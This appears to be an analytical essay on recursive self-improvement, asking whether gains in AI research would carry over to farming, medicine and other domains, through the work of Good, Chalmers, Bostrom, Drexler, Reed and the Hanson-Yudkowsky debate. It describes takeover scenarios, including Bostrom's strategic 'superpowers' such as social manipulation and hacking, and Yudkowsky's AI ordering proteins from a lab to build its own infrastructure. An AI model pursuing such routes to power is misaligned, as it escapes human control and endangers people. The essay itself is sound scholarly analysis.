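# Recursive self-improvement and whether gains in one domain carry over to all others

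## The claim and the steps it depends on

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system then does the next round. Forecasters care about the loop mainly because it might produce a take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A take-off is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years to decades. Many accounts of a fast take-off also rest on an often unstated assumption that getting better at AI research makes a system better at everything else, including work it has no experience of.

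"Everything else" here means other domains. A domain is a field of activity with its own facts, tools and measures of success, such as programming, farming or diplomacy. Domain-specific experience is data, practice or feedback from the domain, whether the system gathers it or people supply it. A farmer's crop diary and a season spent running a farm are both experience of farming.

People disagree about how much of the loop a machine has to run to count as "recursive self-improvement." According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some AI companies apply the phrase to any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others apply it only to AI that does the whole job autonomously. The loose definition covers work that engineers have done for years, since they write the code for new models with help from the previous ones, as the Cornell computer scientist John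 Thickstun points out in the same article. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that no such system exists yet.

Self-improvement is also recursive only if it improves the ability to improve, according to the reference entry at the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish. The entry treats human progress as self-improvement without recursion, because people have passed down knowledge for some fifty thousand years, each generation building on the last, but the brains that make the discoveries have stayed much the same. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run, is a smaller example. A good compiler given its own source code may produce a faster copy of itself, but that copy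 will produce the same program again from the same source code, because it gained only speed.

### What a system could change about itself

A language model is a large neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its model weights, the numbers that training sets. Training begins with an enormous amount of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next word more probable. After enough repetitions, the network can continue text on almost any subject people have written about. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one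 form of this with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The model writes out an attempt, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. The method suits code well because a computer can run the code to check whether it works.

A harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a language model that turn it into an agent. A typical harness gives the model a goal, runs the commands the model writes, feeds the results back, and keeps notes for later. Developers or the agent can rewrite all of this without changing the model's weights.

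"Improving itself" might mean new weights, new training methods or new surrounding code, and the difference matters. Better surrounding code may help with any long job that needs tools, or only with the jobs its designer measured. New weights hold whatever the training run put into them. A new training method adds no skill until someone runs it on data, and that data has to be obtained. If an AI researcher finds a way to learn as much from half the examples, existing farm records become twice as useful, but there are no more of them than before.

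Salvaggio raises the related question of what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In his account, a loop is only as good as the automatic signal that replaces human judgement on a particular task. Even an excellent signal for telling good code from bad provides no information about irrigation.

### Good's argument starts from generality

Most discussions of recursive self-improvement begin with an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

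Good defines his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, so it follows that the machine is better than people at designing machines. The claim now in dispute needs the reverse inference, from designing machines to every other intellectual activity. Skill at machine design is evidence of skill at other activities only if something connects them, and that connection is an extra premise that Good did not need.

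Good expected his machine to become better at everything mostly through education. He imagined a large artificial neural network that learns from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with instruction like a child's. He thought it would be easier to teach if it were something of a robot, because a robot's actions are concrete. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), gives the order of events more plainly. Good would first build a machine with no more latent intelligence than a small lizard, then a far more expensive one to match a baby, and then, for a little extra money, one to match a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine and teach it its own construction before asking it to design a larger and more economical one, so it would have to be taught even machine design.

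Good expected medicine, among other fields, to make giant strides every month once this had happened. The editor was more doubtful in a note at the end of the essay, writing that some problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time. In some fields, the editor added, human scientists might keep an advantage because they get their clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. This objection is about domain-specific experience, so faster thinking does not answer it.

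Later writers started from a less capable machine than Good did. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, though "human-level" still sounds like a broad competence. The current version starts from AI that can do one job, AI research. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating this research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the mechanism. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Because software can run in many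 places at once, AI that could do this job would add the equivalent of millions more workers. They would help build better successors, and the effective workforce would grow again.

That mechanism covers only AI progress and leaves open whether AI progress means progress in everything else, including medicine and farming.

### Three steps

The full claim that a system improves itself at AI research and soon outdoes people at everything comes apart into these steps:

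1. Skill at AI R&D raises skill at AI R&D.
2. The gains reach other domains.
3. The gains reach domains of which the system has no experience.

Recursive self-improvement could continue in one domain without producing gains in others. Suppose each generation of a system writes faster training code than the last, and the developers choose successors by that measure alone. The tenth generation may write much faster training code than the first but be no better at reading X-rays.

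How far the loop goes is a separate question from whether its gains spread to other domains. One new training method might improve performance in law, chemistry and translation together, but the next such method might be too hard to find, so the loop would fail even though its gains had spread. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that the most explosive version, growth towards a vertical asymptote (a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date), requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper also identifies faster-than-exponential growth that has no such asymptote, so progress could still be very rapid if this condition isn't met. Anthropic lists more ordinary obstacles, including chips, electricity and the need for people to review what the machines produce.

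Gains might also spread to many domains but not to those where the system has no experience. A better training method would get more out of existing case reports, textbooks and court judgments, so a system might improve sharply at medicine and law without any new contact with patients or courts. It already has a great deal of experience of both fields, all of it second-hand. The same method might do nothing for a craft whose practitioners never wrote anything down. Gains that do reach domains where the system has no experience have, by definition, reached other domains.

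Published forecasts tend to cover the later steps only briefly. Salvaggio reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead by 2030 or earlier to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Anthropic expects a system that can automate AI R&D to have skills that transfer to the other sciences. It adds that robotics might quickly follow, and it considers a future in which such a model surpasses people altogether and spreads through the wider economy. Anthropic may well be right, but its essay has pages of measurements on coding and AI research and only one sentence on that expectation about other sciences.

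### A programmer in charge of a farm

People use the word "transfer" for different things. In this report, it means a change in performance in one domain caused by training or improvement in another, and it can be positive, zero or negative. Skill transfer appears before any experience of the new domain. Learning transfer appears once that experience begins, as learning that takes less time or fewer resources. Der Spiegel (2026) describes self-improving AI as AI that would "learn to learn better", which is learning transfer or something close to it.

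Suppose a company trains a language model for months on programming alone, then puts it in charge of a farm. The model's original training text included a good deal about farming, so a competent first week would be little evidence that the programming training helped. To find out what that training added, the company could compare the results with, for example, those of a neighbouring farm with the same soil, run by the model as it was before the programming training.

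If skills transfer, the improved system does better than its neighbour in the first week. It keeps the seed drill off the wet bottom field and notices that one cow has stopped eating, while the neighbour does neither. After a year it is probably still ahead, though the gap may have narrowed because the neighbour has been learning too.

If only the ability to learn transfers, the two farms look alike in the first week. Both systems sow on the textbook date, when the soil is still too cold. But the improved system leaves a strip unfertilised to test the fertiliser's effect, and it traces a poor corner of the field to a blocked drain after one wet spell, while the other system needs three. By the following March, its farm is visibly better, although both systems have had the same amount of experience.

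If nothing transfers, the two farms perform equally well in the first week and a year later, because both have improved at the same rate from the same lessons. Negative transfer would produce a worse result. For example, a programmer can try a change, see it fail and restore the old version, but a system that brought this habit to crop spraying could do a lot of damage in a week.

Because farms use software, the improved system might save a great deal of water by repairing the irrigation controller's code. This would be useful, but it is programming, and a fair comparison would score it separately from judgement about soil and animals.

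For a fast take-off, skill transfer and learning transfer differ mainly in how long they take. A system that learns twice as much from each wheat harvest still gets only one harvest a year, and a take-off that lasts days to months may not include one. Old records and simulations would help if they exist and are accurate. Running a thousand copies on a thousand farms would also help, by collecting a thousand results in one season, but the copies could not learn in that season what three successive dry years do to a field. Anthropic concedes the same kind of limit when it says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Learning transfer could therefore be enough for a fast take-off in domains where experience arrives quickly or in bulk. In slow domains, the claim depends on skill transfer or on experience that somebody has already collected.

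### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish whether one step follows from another or needs a further premise, as with Good's definition, but not how large an effect is. Much of the older debate relied on such argument, including the dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected an abrupt take-off, and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected improvements to accumulate gradually. Mathematics can go further in one respect, since a theorem about learning holds for every learner that meets its conditions, however intelligent. However, it is hard to know whether the real world meets those conditions.

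Human beings are the only existing example of minds that cope with nearly every domain, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence of transfer. That evidence comes in two kinds, which are easy to confuse. Psychologists look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. They also train people at one task and measure them at another. Self-improvement is more like this training. A general factor doesn't show that training transfers, because people who are good at chess might tend to be good at arithmetic even if chess lessons did nothing for anyone's arithmetic.

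Experiments on AI systems test the claim most directly, because the experimenter decides what the system trains on and can compare it with an untrained copy. They usually rely on held-out tests, which use tasks that played no part in the system's training or selection. Good proposed a test of this kind in 1965, suggesting that chess programs play from a shuffled back row so that memorised openings would be worthless but the general principles of the game would stay the same. Such a test shows more when the new tasks are further from the old ones, and shuffled chess is still very similar to ordinary chess. These experiments are also usually small compared with the training of a commercial model.

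Released models have the scale that experiments lack, but their developers train them on many fields at once. When a new model is better at both programming and law, the improvement in law may come from the gain in programming, more legal text, or a larger network that helps with everything, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Forecasters have to build an assumption about transfer into take-off models, the equations and scenarios they use to project the loop forward. They can then test how much the projections depend on that assumption, but not whether it is true.

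## Whether skill at AI research brings every other skill

Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, so he did not have to ask whether skill at designing machines would spread to other work. The philosopher Chalmers asked that question in *The Singularity* (2010) and stated fairly precisely what the answer depends on.

### Two abilities, G and H

Good's argument relies on a single quantity called intelligence that one could measure in any system. Many researchers doubt that there is such a quantity, so Chalmers rebuilt the argument without it. His version has two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can build systems with more of it still. H is any ability that people care about, such as the ability to do science. He suggests programming ability as a candidate for G and some particular kind of reasoning for H. There are two premises:

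1. G is self-amplifying, starting from human beings.
2. G "loosely tracks" H in the systems that people build and in the systems that those systems build.

It follows that, "absent defeaters", both G and H will rise far beyond human levels. A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

For premise 1 to hold, people must be able to build a machine with more G than they have, and each improvement in a system's G must bring at least a proportionate improvement in the best G it can build. Let δ be the ratio of the first machine's G to the human level. Every later generation then multiplies G by at least δ, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, G passes a hundred times the human level by the 49th generation. Premise 1 alone is enough for this conclusion about G,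 but the calculation doesn't involve H, so the conclusion about H also needs the tracking premise.

G loosely tracks H if, for every level y of H, there is some level x of G such that any system with G above x has H above y. For the programmer in charge of a farm, this means that for any standard of judgement about crops and animals, however high, some level of programming skill guarantees it. G may have to rise a great deal to bring a small rise in H. In one of Chalmers's illustrations, a hundredfold gain in H takes a thousandfold gain in G. If G grows by a tenth per generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if H grew as fast as G.

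But the relation has to hold at every level. Suppose that people score 1 on both abilities, and that H rises in step with G until both reach 3. H then stops, because further progress in farming depends on the seasons, which no programmer can speed up. The early generations would show a perfect correlation, but G could go on to 100 or 1,000 while H stayed at 3. No amount of G guarantees an H of 4, so premise 2 is false. Evidence that two abilities have risen together so far, or that they tend to go together in people, therefore supports the premise only if the relation persists at levels nobody has observed.

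Premise 2 could also be true without a fast take-off. Loose tracking requires only that enough G will eventually produce any level of H, which holds even if H gains just one point each time G grows tenfold. At that rate, raising H from 1 to 100 would take 99 tenfold increases in G, or 2,392 generations if each generation raises G by a tenth.

Chalmers calls failures of premise 2 "correlation obstacles" and doesn't claim to have ruled them out. He allows that programming ability might explode without comparable gains in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, to wage war or to make peace. He calls the extent to which such abilities improve together a "substantive open question". He suspects that enough of them do for an explosion to be interesting, though he thinks it is most likely to be stopped by people or machines choosing not to build the next system.

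He defends the premise with two points. The first is that the relation need not hold for every possible AI, only within some type of system that can go on producing better systems of the same type. A line of narrow code optimisers would break the correlation for AI in general but leave it intact among, for example, systems with a broad education. This rescues the premise, but somebody then has to choose to build the broad type, so part of the breadth comes from that choice.

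Chalmers's other, more important point is that G doesn't have to bring H itself, as long as it brings what he calls H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. He uses happiness as an example. A better designer wouldn't necessarily be happier, but it might be able to design happy systems. Similarly, the improved programmer could be bad at farming and still be able to build a system that farms well.

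H′ makes the argument much easier to accept, but it also changes what carries over. In the original version, the programmer's skill transfers to farming, so the programmer has better judgement about soil and cows. Under H′, the programmer has to make a farmer and needs the materials to do so.

Chalmers remarks in a footnote that a lack of resources might count either as a circumstance that prevents a system from using an ability or as a sign that the system never had it. It therefore isn't obvious how a shortage affects the argument. Suppose a system can't improve farming because it lacks data from farms. If the shortage is only a circumstance, it is one of the defeaters that Chalmers set aside, and the argument remains sound even though farming doesn't improve. If the shortage means that the system never had the ability, premise 2 is false.

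### Six superpowers and a formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in terms of strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six tasks that would matter to a machine with large ambitions: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He says that a system has a "superpower" if it excels at one of them. Intelligence amplification, the skill of making AI systems more intelligent, is the closest to AI R&D.

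Bostrom grants that an early self-improving AI would have to be good at mathematics, programming and computer science but might be poor at much else. He doesn't expect this to last, because a system with enough skill at intelligence amplification could build whatever mental modules it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. This is close to Chalmers's H′, applied to the system itself.

The argument relies on a distinction between direct reach, which is what a system can do now, and indirect reach, which is what it could do after developing the technology it lacks. Every intellectual ability is within the indirect reach of a system that is good enough at amplifying intelligence. But indirect reach doesn't take into account how long that development would take. Bostrom says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, assuming people eventually build one.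 He adds that a superintelligence would develop the missing technology much sooner. That is plausible, but it needs a separate argument about speed.

He is also unsure whether such a lopsided system is possible. He imagines an engineering AI that designs molecular machines superbly and can do nothing else. To do its job, it might have to interpret vague requests, foresee how a design would behave in use, deal with unexpected faults and procure materials. The same may be true of AI research. A system that runs a whole laboratory has to understand what people want from a model and decide which surprising results justify a month of computing time. If so, any system able to carry out recursive self-improvement would already be fairly broad, because its builders would have had to make it so first. This would be a reason to expect breadth even if research skill did not transfer to other skills.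 That breadth would still leave out many skills a laboratory doesn't need, such as judging livestock.

Bostrom's argument about speed starts from a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality, and it comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than half of the effort, and from then on each gain adds substantially to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance is constant, the result is exponential growth. In a second case, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. This system's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after it takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is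 a thousand times as capable. He offers both cases as illustrations and says the formula is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

Bostrom's formula has one number for intelligence. Gains in programming and gains in nursing go into the same total, so the formula can't represent a system that improves at only one of them. A separate equation for each domain could. Farming ability would then improve at a rate equal to the design effort spent on farming divided by the recalcitrance of farming. Suppose that the effort grows a thousandfold, but the system already learns all it can from each harvest and still gets one harvest a year. Farming ability improves no faster than before, so recalcitrance, which is the ratio of effort to improvement, has also risen a thousandfold. Bostrom does allow recalcitrance to vary, but we can predict very little about a given domain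 from a huge increase in effort until somebody has estimated the domain's recalcitrance.

Bostrom argues that, in at least some domains, a system can improve by reading. Besides its algorithms, a system has content, such as facts, stored perceptions and libraries of special skills. He imagines a distant successor to TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. The successor reads as fast as TextRunner but understands as well as a ten-year-old, and it finishes the Library of Congress within a few weeks. It then knows far more than any human and thinks much faster, so he counts it as at least weakly superintelligent. He calls the stock of ready-made material a content overhang.

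In this story a single ability, reading, produces gains in every field that has books. The system still has to learn medicine from medical books and law from law books. Its ability to learn carries over from field to field, but the books contain experience that people took centuries to gather.

In Bostrom's scenario, a system gains ability quickly by reading what humans have written, but only if it reached human level without having had access to this material or been able to digest it. Today's language models don't fit that description well, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the start. A model that automates AI research will already have read much of the material. Its successors can't repeat the gain from a first reading, but they might learn a lot more from the same text, and nobody knows how much more.

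So the direct version of Chalmers's argument requires skill transfer, but H′, indirect reach and the library require only learning transfer and access to data. This makes it more plausible that gains in AI research would spread widely, but not that they would spread quickly.

### Services developed one at a time

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to automate the tasks that make up AI R&D, and AI technology to improve faster and faster as a result. He expects this improvement to happen across many separate systems rather than centre on a single mind, and no system needs to rewrite itself. Each system provides a service, such as translation or engineering design. Developers, who would increasingly be AI systems too, make each service for its task.

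*Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a future Google Translate that outperforms every human translator in hundreds of languages and can handle multilingual puns, but is still a translation app.

Drexler argues that learning and competence are separable. Being excellent at developing translators is different from being able to translate. He describes general intelligence as a general ability to develop new capabilities, and holds that broad capabilities are best built by combining well-focused ones. A better translator would not improve a surgical robot, but better development tools might improve both.

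Drexler's disagreement with Bostrom is narrower than it first appears. Drexler expects AI services eventually to cover every domain at a superintelligent level, partly because developing new services is itself a service. If adding a domain took almost no time or resources, a customer could hardly tell a million separate services from one general system. For a fast take-off, the disagreement that matters is over how much time and resources each new domain would take once AI does the development work. Drexler distinguishes basic AI research from applications in the world, and he expects deployed systems to learn by pooling their experience, as self-driving cars can, so part of the time needed for a new domain would be time spent in use.

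One reply to Drexler is that language models have turned out differently. A single network trained on text can translate, write programs and discuss contract law without a separate service for each. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but he thinks his abstract model fits today's reality quite well. These points can both be true. The training text already contained translations, programs and contracts, so the network learned from examples of all three. Its range shows that one system can have many skills, but doesn't show whether any of them came from another.

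### Practice

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the sharpest recent case against the idea that gains in AI research would spread to every other field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI R&D, but he argues that this would not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields from inside a data centre. His reason is that AI systems get good at what they practise, and AI companies have no way to let them practise most things there. He argues that the material for practice will come mainly from using AI in the economy.

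Reed's evidence on practice comes from the trade in reinforcement-learning environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, a company that sells them, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to patch one failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks that if this training generalised well, progress would not come one patch at a time. This is suggestive, but a company might buy a patch because it is cheaper than waiting for general improvement. He admits that he may be underrating reinforcement learning, and adds that AI companies have had more than a year to show him wrong. One reader commented that generalisation can arrive suddenly, after a long period in which more training seems to do nothing, and that nobody knows at what point this happens. That is a fair reason not to extrapolate from the patches, but it is not evidence that any system is about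 to reach that point.

Reed is more persuasive about data. For most jobs, he points out, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. He compares training on this to teaching AlphaZero, a game-playing program, from chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people left online is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have been painful and would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other fields are in that position now.

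AI researchers could invent learning methods that need far less data. Reed replies that even a huge gain in efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. That is true, but a complete lack of data is rarer than he suggests. Farming, for example, has yield records, soil surveys, weather archives and tractor logs. Reed's own example is the question of which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. AI companies may well have no data on that, but the Ukrainian army has a great deal. In such cases the obstacle is access, which a company might gain through a contract. Reed seems to agree, since he concludes that the owners of data have far more power than they realise.

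He has two arguments against simulating the missing experience. The first is that the results are hard to score. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, he reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Programming is about the easiest field in which to check an answer. If an AI were trained in politics on mock elections, it would be much harder to tell whether it was improving at politics or only at the mock elections.

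His second argument, which he calls Hayekian after the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by buying things, so before a product goes on sale there is nothing to copy into a simulation. Reed has experienced something like this when playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and by the fifth minute it no longer fits the game. The argument seems right about markets, elections and negotiations, where the outcome depends on what other people decide. It applies much less to the physical sciences and the biological parts of farming. Wheat has no preferences, so a simulation of its growth fails only if the science or the measurements are poor.

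An objection that is harder for Reed to answer is that a system need not know everything before it leaves the data centre. It could leave with an excellent method for learning on the job and become competent at each new thing within hours. Reed answers that researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems to try it on, which evolution had. But a laboratory also has many kinds of problem, and it could develop the method on some of them and keep the rest for testing. People learn to program and to negotiate treaties between states, though evolution never selected for either skill. The problems need to be varied enough, but they don't have to cover every domain, and argument alone can't determine how much variety is enough.

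### What a good AI researcher still needs from a domain

None of this refutes the main reply to both Drexler and Reed, which is that a good enough AI researcher can build the training for any domain. Builders don't need the skill they are building. For example, programmers who play chess badly have written programs that beat champions. An automated researcher could do the same in every field by gathering the available material, writing a simulator, choosing a way to score attempts and training a specialist. This is an example of Chalmers's H′, and Drexler's development services are much the same thing.

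To train a chess program, a system skilled at AI research needs little information beyond the rules of the game. The rules fit on a few pages and determine who has won, and a program that follows them can play itself as often as computing power allows. Formal mathematics is similar, because a program can check each step of a proof.

An AI researcher needs more than research skill to train a system to farm. The researcher could write a crop simulator from published agronomy, but it would include only what agronomists have measured, mostly on other people's land. It would show that wheat needs nitrogen, but not that the bottom field has flooded more often since the neighbour filled in his ditch. The researcher also has to know what counts as success. The owner may want the largest crop this year or healthy soil in ten years, and may not know which until the fields start to look depleted. Finally,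 somebody has to try the trained system on real land to find out whether it learned to farm or learned the quirks of the simulator. If the simulator was wrong, the researcher needs the results of that trial to correct it.

A better researcher would need less of this. It could choose the most informative trials, put cheap sensors in every field and use what is already known about similar crops. An AI company with enough money could even set up its own farms or, as Reed suggests, its own factories, with workers who wear cameras and motion sensors. He presents this as an alternative to deploying AI in the wider economy, and expects that it would also take a lot of time and money. The experience would still have to come from the domain itself. It takes minutes to see whether a program runs or crashes, perhaps weeks to get results from a sales campaign, and years to get them from an orchard.

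The real disagreement between the optimists and the sceptics is about how much experience a well-designed learner would need. An automated researcher might be able to train a good negotiator from existing transcripts and a dozen live negotiations, or it might need ten thousand live ones. If a dozen is enough, Reed's objection gives little reason to doubt a fast take-off. Neither Reed nor Bostrom offers a way to estimate the number.

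## Whether competence is a general method or stored knowledge

People disagreed about how much experience a good learner needs long before language models existed. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of blog posts in 2008, and again in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. "Foom" is their slang for a very fast take-off. Their official subject was whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but much of the argument was about whether a mind is capable mainly because it has a good method of learning or because it has already learned a great deal.

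### Architecture and content

Both men used "architecture" for the basic design of a mind and "content" for what fills it, such as facts, routines and strategies. Hanson thought most of a mind's competence came from its content. He compared a mind to a city. New York's roads and subway lines may be in the wrong places, and a planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but Hanson predicted few people would move there. New York is valuable because many people are already there, doing particular things.

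Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps them to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its inventions don't seem to have made it radically more productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He also argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

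Yudkowsky blamed Engelbart's failure on weak recursion, meaning that what the team produced did too little to help it produce more. That seems fair, since a better mouse saves its designer some time but doesn't improve the designer's brain. But this explanation doesn't answer the point about users. Accounting software gets better partly because accountants complain about it, and toolmakers who built only for each other would never hear those complaints.

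Both men admired Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had a simple design and could modify itself. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, so he began Cyc, an enormous database of facts that people entered by hand. Hanson accepted this diagnosis. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that people had been adding facts to Cyc for many years and it had not begun to improve rapidly either. Hanson replied that it might need more content or a different format. The two programs are awkward for both sides, because Eurisko stalled despite its elegant method and Cyc learned slowly despite its huge stock of knowledge.

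### An AI that starts with almost no knowledge

*Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), written after the live debate, describes the scenario Hanson was arguing against. In this scenario, there are many undiscovered insights into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. One team finds a powerful one and builds an AI around it. The AI searches for more insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, and rebuilds itself to use each one, until it is extremely good at thinking. It still knows almost nothing about the world, but it learns so fast that after a few weeks it knows more than everyone else combined.

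The AI in this story has a much better way of learning farming and medicine but no existing skill in either, so the scenario is an extreme case of learning transfer. It learns everything it knows about farming in the last few weeks. Yudkowsky expected it to get a lot of this knowledge from the internet and the rest by observing the world directly. For physical work, he suggested that it could work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and receive the finished proteins 72 hours later.

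Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights would be enough to build a mind, and said at another point that one or two might give a project the decisive advantage. Hanson's main objection was that so few insights could not do so much. He cited research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers tend to recognise each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones, and that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. This is decent evidence about how people have made progress so far, but weaker evidence about a machine that could redesign the way it learns, because nobody had built one that could do so for long.

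Yudkowsky also argued from speed. A computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred, so he imagined a mind that works like a human brain but a million times faster, thinking a year's worth of thoughts in 31 seconds. An audience member objected that a machine trying to make money on the world's exchanges would still be limited by their speed. Yudkowsky answered that it could build its own infrastructure, as people did when they built factories, and that sending for proteins by post was only the cleverest first step he could think of.

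But if the AI thought a million times faster than humans, the 72-hour wait for the proteins would seem to it like more than 8,000 years, and a wheat harvest would seem to take a million years. It could learn everything possible from the existing evidence, but then it would have to wait for new evidence.

### A master trick for getting content

In his most effective reply, Yudkowsky agreed that minds need content but said Hanson's argument also requires that there be "no master trick to learning or producing content".

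His main example of such a trick was science. Chemists and biologists used the same experimental method and developed their specialised skills afterwards. He also mentioned Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, but conceded that nobody can compute it in full and a real mind would have to approximate it. He tried to think of a case with no master trick and came up with agriculture, but then decided that it had one too. First somebody has the idea of growing plants, and then people become skilled at growing many different ones.

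Hanson replied that science needed enough people communicating with each other, but no change to anyone's brain. He thought people had probably tried something similar many times before, on too small a scale. This makes science a poor model for the AI the two men usually pictured, one clever machine working alone in a basement, and a better model for millions of copies of a machine that share their results.

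Yudkowsky seems right that master tricks exist, but his examples also show their limits. A biologist who knows the experimental method knows to run an experiment and how to avoid being fooled by the result, but has to run it to learn the result. Early farmers who could grow wheat knew to plant seeds and save the best ones, and they still had to learn when to flood a rice field. No trick can recover a fact that the available evidence leaves open. But if competence comes from a master trick plus the results of applying it, the trick's existence is a reason to expect one system to become competent in many domains, given time.

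Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing about this when they discussed employees. Hanson said that most people at a firm like Jane Street are useful because they have learned a particular job, from other people and from practice. Yudkowsky answered that the firm first had to find very smart people and then teach them the job. Both are probably right, since a trader can need both intelligence and training.

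Hanson allowed for one kind of sudden jump. If engineers learned to scan a human brain and run it on a computer, an almost correct copy would be useless, but a correct one would work as well as the original and have all of its content. So he accepted that a machine could in principle become broadly competent overnight, but he thought it would need to receive a mind's worth of content at once.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

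In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts, but this one started with only the rules and made random moves at first. Its neural network took in a position, gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used these numbers to look ahead, and it usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. After each game, training adjusted the network towards the moves the search had preferred and towards predicting the winner correctly. The better network improved the next search, which produced better games to train on.

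After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human player. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Robin Hanson. People had spent centuries working out Go tactics and teaching them to children, and DeepMind got a stronger player by discarding that knowledge. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, the need for such accumulated knowledge would prevent AI from improving rapidly in many domains at once. Hanson had also expected an AI project to depend on components from many specialised companies, but a single laboratory built AlphaGo Zero, using a simpler design than before.

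Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools can be powerful on particular tasks. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression, a simple way of fitting a line to data, beats people at many kinds of prediction. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He doubted that a few of these tools, simply combined, could do most of the work in the world economy. He still thought so in 2019, when he described intelligence to an interviewer as a matter of having many tools that are not fully general (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

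AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so it can't show by itself whether gains carry over to other domains. Silver and colleagues (2017) introduced its successor, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play With a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but they trained a new network from scratch for each game. The chess network couldn't play shogi, and its training didn't help the shogi network learn faster.

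The method that DeepMind's researchers developed for Go also worked for chess and shogi, but the skill that a network gained from millions of games against itself did not transfer to other games. The transfer came from an improvement in AI research. An automated AI researcher would be in the position of DeepMind's researchers, which gives some reason to expect its discoveries to be useful in many fields, provided that each field offers something to train on.

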